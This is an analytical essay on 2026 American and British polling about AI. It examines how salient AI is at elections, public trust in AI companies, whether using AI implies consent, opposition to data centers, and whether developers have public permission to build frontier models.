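AI is a secondary issue for American voters. In October 2026, 35% called it one of the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy. When pollsters ask people to name the country's biggest problem without suggesting answers, almost nobody mentions AI. Even opinions that people keep after hearing opposing arguments may have little effect on politics if few of those people care enough to act on them.

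Pollsters use the term "issue salience" for how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. They measure it in three ways, which give very different results for AI.

### Why the measures disagree

Some pollsters ask people to name the most important problem facing the country, then sort the replies into categories. The replies show what people are already thinking about, which depends heavily on the news. Other pollsters read out a list of issues and ask how important each one is. Scores are much higher on these questions because the list reminds people of issues they might not have thought of, and they can usually call as many of them important as they like. Pollsters can also ask which single issue matters most to someone's vote, but the results leave out the issues people rank second. If every voter ranked the cost of living first and AI second, AI would score 0% on this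 question and might score close to 100% on a list.

Polls can give very different figures for the same issue. In July 2026, 4% of American adults named health care as the country's most important problem, according to Gallup (2026). In October, 69% told AP-NORC that it was among the most important issues for their vote, as reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Most of this gap comes from the difference between the questions, because opinion did not change that much in three months.

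### Naming the top problem

Gallup's monthly tables have no category for AI. The nearest one, "advancement of computers/technology," stayed below 0.5% in every month from January to July 2026 except April, when it reached 1%. In July's sample of 1,200 adults, below 0.5% means fewer than six people after weighting. Respondents could name several problems, and the July answers add up to 133%, so a one-answer limit doesn't explain the low figure.

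Other categories probably contain some worry about AI. If someone who fears losing a job to AI answers "jobs," Gallup would count that answer under unemployment. Someone angry about electricity prices near a data center might appear under the cost of living. But only 1% to 3% named unemployment in any month of 2026, so even if all of them had been thinking of AI, AI's total would have stayed under 4%.

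Voters can care about an issue that scores low on this question. In July, guns, drugs and the situation with China were also below 0.5%, and abortion was at 1%. Nobody named Social Security, though few politicians would think they could safely cut it. Its absence shows that people didn't see it as a current crisis, and AI's low score may mean the same.

The measure reacts quickly when a crisis arrives. In early February, fewer than 0.5% named war in the Middle East. The United States and Israel then went to war with Iran, and the figure rose to 8% in April before falling to 3% in July. AI produced no comparable jump in the first half of the year. Gallup finished its July interviews on July 19, too early to show any effect of the resignation and public warnings in September.

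### Rating issues on a list

Many more people call AI an important issue when they see it on a list. AP-NORC surveyed 1,119 adults on October 8–12, with a margin of error of ±3.9 points. EconoTimes reports that 85% put the economy among the most important issues for their vote, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the Iran war and 35% AI.

The 35% may describe registered voters rather than all adults. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds Economy and Cost of Living Tie as Top Midterm Issues* (2026), which appears to cover the same poll, gives 62% for the Iran war "in the all-adult results," while the later article gives 64%. The difference hardly matters when AI is 29 points behind the war, but it is relevant to anyone citing the 35% as the view of all Americans.

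Scores also depend on how the answer options are worded. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters told Pew the economy was "very important" to their vote. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) puts the share who called it "extremely important" at 50%, the same as for health care. Both polls were taken in October, so the stronger adverb probably explains most of the 34-point gap. AI's 35% therefore means little alone and is useful mainly in comparison with other figures from the same poll, where AI scored about two-fifths as high as the economy.

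A question about importance can produce an even higher figure when respondents don't have to compare the issue with others, such as gas prices or health insurance. For example, 91% in Quinnipiac's September poll called it very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, according to Claims Journal. A legislator can take the 91% as evidence that voters would approve of guardrails, but the 35% is a better guide to how many might remember the vote at the next election.

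Several autumn polls asked about data centers instead of AI itself. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war led Gallup's list in October. EconoTimes reports that 47% of registered voters in that survey called Iran extremely important to their vote, and that 30% said the same of data-center construction.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,765 adults that ended the day before the midterm elections, 42% of registered voters said that limiting data-center construction was very important or the most important issue (Lange, 2026, *Factbox-Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections*). Slightly fewer, 38%, said the same about keeping transgender girls and women out of women's sports, which has been a subject of campaign advertising for much longer.

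These results don't directly measure how much voters care about frontier AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters opposed building data centers in their community, but a person can object to the noise or the electricity bills without having a view on the AI that companies train there. Gallup's 30% would also include people who consider data centers extremely important because they want the jobs.

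### What decided the vote

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 48% of registered voters said the cost of living was the top issue in deciding how they would vote, 26% chose democratic norms and 13% chose immigration. All other answers, including "not sure," made up about 13%, so AI was the top issue for at most that share. Its actual share was probably far lower, because the 13% also includes health care, crime and the war.

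Surveys of people who voted on November 3 found similar results. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) describes a survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states. PBS News reported on election night that about 4 in 10 called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy. Knox (2026) says in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* that NBC's exit polls also found voters most concerned with economics.

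Even voters who care a lot about AI may have had no way to vote on it. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked Americans on October 9–13 which party they trusted to do a better job on each of 13 issues. On AI, 26% chose the Democrats, 19% the Republicans and 6% both equally, while 49% trusted neither. That was the highest "neither" share for any of the issues, eight points above the share for reducing corruption in government. On health care, the Democrats led by 23 points and only 30% trusted neither party.

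An issue can decide a vote only if the candidates differ on it. Claims Journal reported that many candidates from both parties were running against AI expansion, so in some districts a voter who opposed it could have been satisfied with either candidate. A poll asking which issue decided people's votes would miss that voter's opposition. The same article called AI a key issue in the midterms. That may be true of what candidates talked about, but it doesn't describe well what voters said they were voting on.

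| How the poll measured salience | AI or the nearest item | Other issues in the same poll |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem, unprompted (Gallup, July 2026) | Computers and technology, under 0.5% | Government 28%, immigration 12%, health care 4% |
| Among the most important issues for their vote (EconoTimes, AP-NORC, October 2026) | AI, 35% | Economy 85%, health care 69%, Iran war 64% |
| Extremely important to their vote (EconoTimes, Gallup, October 2026) | Data-center construction, 30% | Iran 47% |
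| Very important or the most important issue (Lange, Reuters/Ipsos, November 2026) | Limiting data centers, 42% | Transgender athletes 38% |
| Top issue in deciding their vote (Lange, Reuters/Ipsos, November 2026) | At most about 13% | Cost of living 48%, democratic norms 26%, immigration 13% |

### Britain

The two main British trackers also use different methods. Ipsos asks people, without prompting, to name the most important issue facing Britain and then any other important issues, and combines the answers in its Issues Index. YouGov shows people a list and lets them pick up to three. Immigration, the economy and the health service were among the leading issues in both trackers for most of 2024 and 2025, while AI ranked far below them in the Ipsos index.

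YouGov's list did not include AI as a separate issue at the start of 2025, so Britons who worried about it had to choose a related issue, such as the economy or defense, or leave it out. YouGov also lets respondents choose only three issues, which lowers every issue's score. The scores on its list can total at most 300%, while the five issues that EconoTimes reported from AP-NORC's poll alone total 337%. A British figure from either tracker would therefore look low beside AP-NORC's 35% even if Britons cared as much about AI as Americans do.

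### Has AI become more important since 2023?

AI has probably become more important to American voters since 2023, but most of the evidence is indirect. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) found that AI and automation were not prominent in parties' platforms or social media posts in Europe or the United States. The paper's own survey ran in October and November 2024. Two years later, candidates from both American parties were campaigning against AI expansion, and national pollsters were including AI or data centers in their questions about election issues.

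But pollsters choose which issues to list partly by what candidates and journalists are discussing, so AI's appearance on those lists is better evidence of elite attention than of voters' priorities. AP-NORC's 35% is a single reading, so it can't show a rise. Gallup has asked its question repeatedly, and its technology category was as low in July 2026 as in January.

AI is still a low-salience issue in the sense that hardly anyone considers it the country's top problem or votes mainly because of it. But voters no longer ignore it, and about a third now put it among the issues that matter most to their vote. That would be enough to swing many elections if these voters agreed on what they wanted and the candidates disagreed.

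### Why politicians pay attention to salience

Research generally finds that governments respond more to majority opinion on issues people care about. The sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed the evidence in 2003 and concluded that public opinion substantially affects policy and that salience strengthens the effect. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), by the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, compared opinion with law on 39 policies across the American states. Policy matched the majority's view only about half the time, and salience was among the largest influences on whether it did.

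A simple calculation shows why a legislator might ignore a large majority.

**A hypothetical example.** Suppose 80% of a district supports a rule for AI companies and 20% opposes it. Only 1% of the supporters would change their vote over it, but 10% of the opponents would, perhaps because they work in the industry. Backing the rule then gains and loses the following shares of the electorate:

gain = 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.8%

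loss = 0.20 × 0.10 = 2.0%

The legislator loses votes by backing the rule, even though four-fifths of the district supports it. With the same level of support, if 3% of supporters would change their vote, the gain rises to 2.4% of the district and backing the rule becomes the safer choice.

Companies also have more influence when voters aren't paying attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in several European countries and Japan. He argued that business usually prevails on technical subjects that voters care little about, because politicians defer to managers' expertise and have little to gain by opposing them. Rules for testing frontier models are about as technical as takeover law, and AI companies have much of the expertise.

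None of this research proves that salience alone causes governments to act. An accident that draws voters' attention also gives legislators a direct reason to respond, so public attention and government action can increase together even if legislators ignore polls.

### The September agreement and the state laws

President Trump announced the AI industry's voluntary safety agreement on September 29, 2026, after a White House lunch with industry leaders. The executives' promises took the place of new federal rules, so a company does not break the law by abandoning them.

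Claims Journal notes that Quinnipiac published its poll the next day. In it, 81% said safety should come before innovation, as well as the large majority who supported mandatory independent standards. The agreement included the outside assessment the public wants but didn't make it mandatory. The industry therefore kept control over whether and how it would comply, which is roughly what Culpepper's argument would predict for an issue most voters don't vote on.

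Public pressure may still have played a part. The announcement came five weeks before the midterms, after the summer's security breaches and the AI executives' calls for a slowdown, and the White House would have had less reason to make it if nobody had been paying attention. Trump also had reasons to avoid new rules that were unrelated to how much voters care about AI. He has made AI development a centerpiece of his economic agenda, and he worries about China. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% agreed that staying ahead of China is important.

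States have passed AI laws even though few voters consider the issue a priority, and their legislatures have gone further than the White House. A year after vetoing SB 1047, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. At the time of both signings, almost nobody was naming technology as the country's top problem.

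Voters' inattention to AI may affect how demanding the legislation is. SB 53 left out SB 1047's outside audits and its liability for catastrophic harm, and at least one frontier developer, Anthropic, endorsed SB 53. New York's bill also moved closer to the California law during negotiations with the governor. But legislators also weaken bills on subjects voters follow closely, and Newsom gave policy reasons for vetoing SB 1047, so these two laws are weak evidence that inattention made the difference.

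The Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws is harder to explain with the theory. The industry had much to gain from the moratorium and few voters were following the issue, yet the industry lost. Senators may have been listening to the many state attorneys general and Republican governors who had opposed the moratorium, and whose power was at stake. Organized groups and officials can care a great deal about an issue that ordinary voters neglect.

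Britain fits the pattern better, because large majorities want mandatory safety tests and the government hadn't proposed its promised bill on frontier models by the end of 2025.

### Would people act on their views?

People's actions can be better evidence of how much an issue matters to them than their poll answers, particularly if the actions take some effort. Battiston and colleagues tested this with real petitions. Between October 10 and November 4, 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy through the online marketplace Cint.

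Participants were randomly assigned to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or no statement. The politician promised higher productivity and new jobs from automation and AI in the optimistic statement, warned of job losses and worse working conditions in the pessimistic one, and did both in the balanced one. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements. At the end of the survey, those who had chosen a petition got a link to it.

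Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign, but only around 3% did.

This large gap doesn't show that people care less about AI than about other subjects, because the experiment had no petition on immigration or health care for comparison. Perhaps only 1 in 14 would have followed through on those too. Signing also meant leaving the survey, opening another website and giving a name in public. The researchers had wanted to place the link right after the question, when people were still thinking about the petition, but the polling company didn't allow it.

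Battiston and colleagues treat the signatures as a sign of considerable potential for political action, and calculate that the same rate across the American population would produce 6.8 million. This overstates the potential, because people in the survey had just spent several minutes thinking about AI and then received a link to the petition, while most Americans would never see it.

Of the people who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one, so not all the signatures were objections to AI. Only about 1% of the full sample signed the pessimistic petition, which focused on protecting workers from AI. All three petitions concerned jobs and the economy, so we can't tell from them how many people would sign one about testing frontier models or pausing their development.

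The statements changed what people wanted more than what they were willing to do. The pessimistic statement increased the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, but had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by 3.0 and 3.5 points. These drops came from people who had no clear view beforehand of how AI would affect jobs, the group most likely to be giving answers without holding a real opinion.

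The paper's subtitle is too broad in saying that politicizing AI reduces its potential to mobilize people, because the warning about job losses didn't reduce it. A fairer conclusion is that a politician who warned about AI could persuade people without moving them to act. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer had a measurable effect on policy preferences.

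Battiston and colleagues argue that these results help explain politicians' caution. Parties usually gain from issues that divide voters, but the statements in this experiment moved people toward the middle. That explanation fits 2024 better than 2026, when candidates in both parties decided that opposing AI expansion would help them.

### Weak objection, or nearer worries?

Low salience could mean that most people object only mildly to AI development, saying it is moving too fast when asked and then forgetting about it. AP-NORC's October results support this reading. Respondents could evidently choose many issues, so they could have added AI without dropping the economy, health care or the war, but about 65% didn't.

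Comparing that poll with AP-NORC's September survey, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, gives a rough estimate of how many people hold this view without considering AI a major issue for their vote. Even if all of the 35% who put AI among their most important voting issues in October thought it was developing too fast, that would leave 29% (64 minus 35). The true share is probably higher, since some of the 35% must like AI or think the pace is about right.

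Alternatively, people may object strongly to AI but have more immediate problems. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 49% of Americans said their household finances had worsened since January 2025, and 13% said they had improved. Fuel prices had surged because of the war. The Associated Press' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026) reports that supporters of both parties shared those priorities. A parent who can't afford gas may fear superintelligence and still vote on gas prices, because the expense is immediate while the danger from AI is uncertain.

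Some polling on intensity supports this second reading. More than half of Verasight's respondents strongly supported disclosure of safety tests, and Rutgers found growing anger about AI. But choosing "strongly" in a survey takes no more effort than choosing "somewhat," and some of the anger is about jobs or data centers.

Each reading probably describes part of the public. Competition from other issues can explain why so few voters chose AI as their single top issue, but it can't easily explain why most didn't choose AI even when they could pick several. About a third of voters seem to care a good deal about AI, while a large group also wants caution but doesn't give the issue much weight.

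If most objections to AI are mild, it would stay a secondary issue even if prices fell and the war ended. If it ranks low because other worries are more pressing, its importance could rise quickly once they ease, or after an accident that made the danger feel as immediate as gas prices. In Gallup's table, concern about war in the Middle East rose from almost nothing to 8% within two months, and most of that rise had faded by July.

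## Do people trust those who build AI, and does using it count as consent?

About three-quarters of American adults have little or no trust in the people who lead AI companies. Opinions of AI have worsened since 2025, though more Americans use it each year. Few Americans vote on AI, and an AI company could cite its customers as evidence that the public accepts what it is doing, but many of those customers don't trust the company.

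### Trust in the companies

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot.

Some of this may be suspicion of people respondents know little about. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether the people and organizations leading AI development represented respondents' interests, and let them answer that they didn't know enough to say. Forty-six percent chose that answer, 47% said no and 5% said yes. But among those who felt they knew a great deal about AI, 64% said no and 9% said yes.

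Verasight found a similar mix of distrust and uncertainty in June. 43% thought the industry's proposals for its own regulation mainly served the companies, and 33% said they didn't have enough information to judge. When asked whether they trusted the government or the developer Anthropic more to decide if a model was safe, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, but 56% weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

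Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of adults have at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still higher than in 2023 or 2024. Trust fell more among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%. But "businesses" includes any bank or hospital chain that uses AI, so the question is a poor measure of trust in frontier developers. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report a closer measure from Pew's February survey, in which about six in ten adults weren't confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

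### Trust in the government and the parties

People who distrust the companies might still accept AI development if they trusted the government to supervise it, but most Americans have little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. That share rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in 2026, though Gottfried and colleagues show that the parties moved in opposite directions. It fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose by 20 points to 74% among Democrats. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, so many people were probably judging whoever was in office.

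Rutgers found the same reversal in confidence that AI itself will act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and August 2026, that confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The overall figure barely changed, at 46%, but Republicans made up more of the people who were confident and Democrats made up less.

Neither American party is widely trusted on AI. Labow reports that in AP-NORC's September poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. Thirty-one percent approved of President Trump's handling of AI. The parties scored higher, at 38% and 37%, in a poll by the Rainey Center, an advocacy group, probably because that poll didn't offer "neither" as an answer.

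### More use, less approval

The March Quinnipiac poll found that 51% of adults had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% in April 2025. The share who volunteered that they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points.

Gallup found that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, so opinion had improved and then returned almost to where it started. In September 2026, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reported that AI's favorability had fallen sharply since December, in a survey where a majority of respondents used AI at least once a day.

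Both trends have exceptions. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the share of people who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% in the winter of 2026 to 21% in the summer, and the share using it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. Both changes are larger than sampling error would usually produce. Summer vacations might explain some of the decline, but not the rise in non-use from 25% to 34% among people 65 and over.

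Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) found the public more cheerful about AI, with 40% excited, 23% concerned and 35% both. In the same month, Quinnipiac found only 35% excited and 80% concerned, but it asked about the two separately, which accounts for some of the difference. The Axios survey may also have reached unusually keen users, since nearly two-thirds of its respondents used AI at least weekly, while Pew found a month earlier that only about half of adults used chatbots at all.

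### Do users want something different?

Annenberg divides its respondents by how often they used AI in the past month. Heavy users used it many times or almost every day, and light users used it a few times at most.

| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| AI's impact on the country will be positive | 9% | 14% | 29% |
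| AI's impact on jobs will be negative | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| AI's impact on privacy and data security will be negative | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Government has done too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

Heavy users of AI are much less pessimistic about its overall effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that this gap remains after accounting for party, age, education, income and several other traits. People who already like AI are more likely to use it, so the gap doesn't show that using AI makes people like it.

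Users and non-users differ much less on regulation. Non-users were eight points more likely than heavy users to say the government had done too little. Allowing for the survey's design effect of 1.67, the margin of error on that gap is

1.96 × √( 1.67 × ( 0.71 × 0.29 / 253 + 0.63 × 0.37 / 483 ) ) = 0.091, or about 9 points

so the two groups may not differ at all. Heavy users were also the least likely to say the government had done too much. Other surveys agree. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* found majorities of both users and non-users in favor of more regulation, and Johns Hopkins University's *Even People Who Trust AI Want Rules for It* describes support for several proposed rules among regular users and novices alike.

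Pollsters don't appear to have published a similar breakdown for the pace of AI. Users have a better opinion of AI overall, which might make them more relaxed about its pace, but Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults.

### The argument from use to consent

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for the idea that people's choices show what they want more reliably than their survey answers do, because people give up nothing by answering a survey. Applied to AI, the argument is that people have heard the warnings and could avoid the products, but use them anyway. Their subscriptions and attention help fund the next model. On this view, people who continue to use AI accept its development, whatever they tell pollsters.

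The argument that using AI counts as consent is partly right. In Pew's survey, 96% of adults knew at least a little about AI, and 30% said chatbots help their productivity, while only 5% said they hurt it.

But someone who uses a chatbot has judged only that product. A person who takes a pill for headaches hasn't agreed to take whatever the manufacturer invents next. The dispute over frontier development is mostly about future models, which customers can't try yet. Using AI also doesn't seem to mean accepting the rules under which companies make it. In Annenberg's results, nearly two-thirds of the heaviest users think the government has done too little to regulate AI.

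People don't always use AI voluntarily. In the Rutgers survey, which used an opt-in sample, 44% of employed adults used AI for work and 31% said their job required it. If everyone whose job requires AI does use it, about 70% of workplace users (31 divided by 44) are required to. Quinnipiac found that 42% of Gen Z adults had used AI for school or work projects, and some of them must have been told to. Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the Rutgers report, says people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us."

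In the same survey, however, 72% had used at least one major AI tool and 68% used AI for personal purposes, so very few people can be using it only because an employer insists. AI summaries at the top of search results are a better example of unchosen use. Six in ten adults told Pew that they read these summaries. Another 10% weren't sure whether they did, and it is hard to see how they could have consented to a technology they don't know whether they have used.

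The best reply is that customers could leave and mostly don't. In Quinnipiac's March poll, at most 31% of respondents had never used AI tools, even if everyone who gave no answer is counted as a non-user. In September, 74% distrusted the industry's leaders. Unless many users had quit in between, at least four in ten adults must have both used AI and distrusted the people behind it, enough that the companies would notice if they all stopped.

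No single customer can slow AI development by cancelling a subscription. Suppose a woman values her chatbot at $300 a year and would give up $1,000 a year to have frontier development slowed. If she cancels, she loses the $300 and the companies carry on. If she votes for a law that slows every company, she has some chance of getting what she wants, and she can probably keep the chatbot. So it makes sense for her to keep using AI and support the law. Her subscription shows that she thinks the chatbot is worth the price, but not how she would vote.

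The reply does count against the different claim that the public rejects AI altogether. People who found today's products intolerable would presumably stop using them even if doing so made no difference to the companies.

It would be just as wrong to treat non-users as objectors, because most of them just don't seem to want AI, though some may object to it on principle. About half of American adults don't use chatbots. Six in ten of these non-users told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason, more than cited worries about privacy or accuracy, and around seven in ten said they were unlikely to start in the next year. Still, they haven't consented to anything, and if frontier models are dangerous, they will be exposed to the danger too.

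### Where residents can refuse

People can refuse AI collectively by opposing data centers. Developers usually need permits from state or local officials, who have more reason to consider angry residents than a chatbot company has to consider one canceled subscription. By the time Annenberg published its summer survey, New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centers. According to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia, public opposition has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion in projects. But Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, note that data center operators and landowners are suing back, and argue that aging power grids threaten the building boom far more than local opposition does.

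Opposition to a local data center rose from 65% to 72% between Quinnipiac's March and September polls. Other polls give a wide range of figures:

- Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports that about 70% of adults told Gallup they were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed. More people objected to a data center than to a nuclear power plant, according to Gioino (2026), in *Americans would rather live near a nuclear power plant*.
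- An August poll of registered voters by Embold Research put opposition at 75%, as reported in TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). Strong support had fallen from 13% to 4% in a year.
- Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) gives only 50% opposed to one within three miles of their home, but that was up from 28% in January.

The lower figures come partly from questions that make it easier to stay neutral. In Annenberg's summer survey, 61% opposed new data centers and 25% neither supported nor opposed them. The increase in opposition is more informative than its level, because it appears in every poll that repeated its question.

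Using AI makes almost no difference to whether people oppose data centers. Annenberg found 60% of heavy users opposed, compared with 64% of non-users. *Vast majority of Americans oppose data centers while using AI* (Rowe, 2026) describes another September poll, in which 69% of respondents acknowledged using AI while a large majority opposed data centers. People don't seem to think that using a chatbot means accepting the data centers that run it, at least not near them.

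### Power bills, noise or AI itself?

People who oppose a data center may not object to AI itself. When Quinnipiac asked opponents for their reasons in March, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. But interviewers read out only those three reasons, so people who objected mainly to AI could not say so. The poll shows that worries about resources are common among opponents, but it doesn't measure how many also dislike AI.

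Two other polls suggest that the practical objections are real. The Rainey Center found that support rose by a net 31 points when voters heard that modern data centers recycle their water. They heard no counterargument, so the lasting effect is probably smaller. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* describes a November 2025 Harvard survey of 1,000 Americans that compared a data center with a petrochemical plant, a car factory and a warehouse. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the survey, concluded that people judge data centers like other big industrial projects and care more about local quality of life than electricity prices.

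The National Security Institute disagrees. It ran a randomized experiment comparing data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills, and concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities but judge a data center proposal by what they think of the AI industry. Some protesters do, including a demonstrator in Philadelphia quoted in WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026), who objected to surveillance by "unaccountable tech companies." In a Public First poll reported in ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development*, supporters of a local warehouse outnumbered opponents by 21 points, while opponents of a data center outnumbered supporters by 20. Noise and traffic alone seem unlikely to produce a gap that large, since warehouses bring both. In the AI Policy Institute's forced-choice questions, support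 for a local ban fell by 19 points when the alternative included AI safety rules, which would not address water use or noise.

The two university studies may both be accurate for the time they were done. Harvard asked its questions in November 2025, and the National Security Institute began its research in June 2026, after months of rising opposition. Still, Annenberg's results don't fit well with the idea that people see a data center as a symbol of AI as a whole. If they did, heavy AI users should have been much less opposed than non-users, but they weren't. Opposition also rose between Annenberg's two surveys, while expectations about AI's effect on the country hardly changed.

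The evidence is easier to reconcile if people are judging the companies rather than the technology. A heavy user can like a chatbot, distrust the firm that sells it, and see no reason to accept higher electricity bills for that firm's benefit. None of these polls tests that explanation directly, and higher bills alone could explain much of the opposition.

Blocking a data center also does little to protect a town from frontier models, because a model trained abroad would pose much the same risk to its residents. The Rainey Center found that 48% of voters would put local concerns about electricity and water first even if companies built more data centers overseas, while 28% wanted to make it easier to build them at home.

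## Do the polls show that AI developers have, or lack, public permission?

Most Americans want AI companies to work more slowly and under stricter rules than they do now, so developers lack majority approval for their current practice. Some campaigners conclude that the public has refused permission, while others think it has given conditional permission. A skeptic of both views can reply that people have never had a real chance to accept or refuse the risk.

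### What developers and campaigners say about permission

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that the industry could "lose even the social permission" to spend scarce energy on generating tokens, the chunks of text that models produce (PC Gamer, *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI*, 2026). He said companies had to improve things like health, education and productivity to keep that permission, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CEO urges AI developers*.

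Nadella assumed that AI companies already have permission and could lose it by failing to deliver benefits. This is close to what mining executives meant by a social license. But his remarks were about electricity, and a company could meet his standard by curing diseases while exposing people to a catastrophe they had never agreed to risk.

OpenAI's leaders made a broader promise in a May 2023 post on the governance of superintelligence. They wrote that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems needed "strong public oversight" and that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits. They admitted that they didn't yet know how to design such a process. That month, Sam Altman asked the Senate to regulate the industry. Gioino (2026) recounts in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* that two years later Altman told senators that requiring government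 approval would be "disastrous."

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has asked for rules that would bind his own company. He wants frontier models to be rigorously tested and audited, as cars, airplanes and drugs are, and wants the government to block or reverse the release of any model that falls short, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, he also called on the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

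Campaigners have explicitly demanded that AI developers get public permission. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. It didn't specify how much support would count as strong or who would measure it.

### The September poll on having a say

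Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's frontier AI law, launched a nonprofit called Who Decides in September 2026. A poll commissioned for the group surveyed 1,502 registered voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the American public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. Half of respondents said AI was moving too fast, but AI ranked last among 13 issues when respondents were asked what they cared about.

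Few people want billionaires to decide anything on their behalf, so contrasting billionaires with the public makes agreement easy. The contrast also leaves out the bodies that would probably decide, such as Congress or a safety regulator. "The public should decide" could mean a referendum, a law, or letting customers choose what to buy.

Still, the poll is evidence that people want authority over the decision, whether they would use it to approve or to object. Questions about pace can't measure this, because someone might think AI is developing at about the right speed and still object that nobody asked them.

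Bores also told Gioino that 80% of Americans want more regulation of AI. Gioino replied that 65% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center the government had done too little. Both figures are defensible. In a YouGov poll in the spring, 75% wanted AI somewhat or much more regulated, and a person can want somewhat more regulation without blaming the government for the lack of it.

### Has the public refused?

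Supporters of a pause or a ban come closest to saying that the public has refused permission. ControlAI calls its British results a mandate, and supporters of the Sanders–Casar bill cite the 68% of voters who backed it. Their argument needs roughly these steps:

1. Frontier development puts the public at risk, so developers need the public's permission.
2. The public gives or refuses permission through majority opinion.
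3. A majority wants development slowed, and wants safety rules that the law doesn't impose.
4. Therefore developers lack permission for what they are doing.

The claim about a slowdown is true, but the size of the majority depends on whether the question gives a reason. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) prints the wording and results of two polls taken about a week apart.

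| What US AI companies should do | CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | Quinnipiac, September 24–27 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 12% | 30% |
| Slow down | 43% | 47% |
| Keep the current pace | 37% | 14% |
| Speed up | 7% | 5% |

Quinnipiac's options were to stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated," while CBS asked about the speed of research and development and gave no reason for any option. The safety clause is the most likely cause of most of the 22-point gap in support for stopping or slowing, although Quinnipiac also interviewed by phone and CBS online. In the CBS poll, only 55% supported stopping or slowing, including 41% of Republicans.

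Support for rules is much larger. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards. No federal law requires such standards, and California's SB 53 stops short of requiring them.

People can want AI development to slow down without refusing developers permission to continue. In the CBS poll, 87% wanted development to continue at some speed (43 plus 37 plus 7). On this evidence, the public has refused the current pace and the lack of binding rules, but not frontier development altogether.

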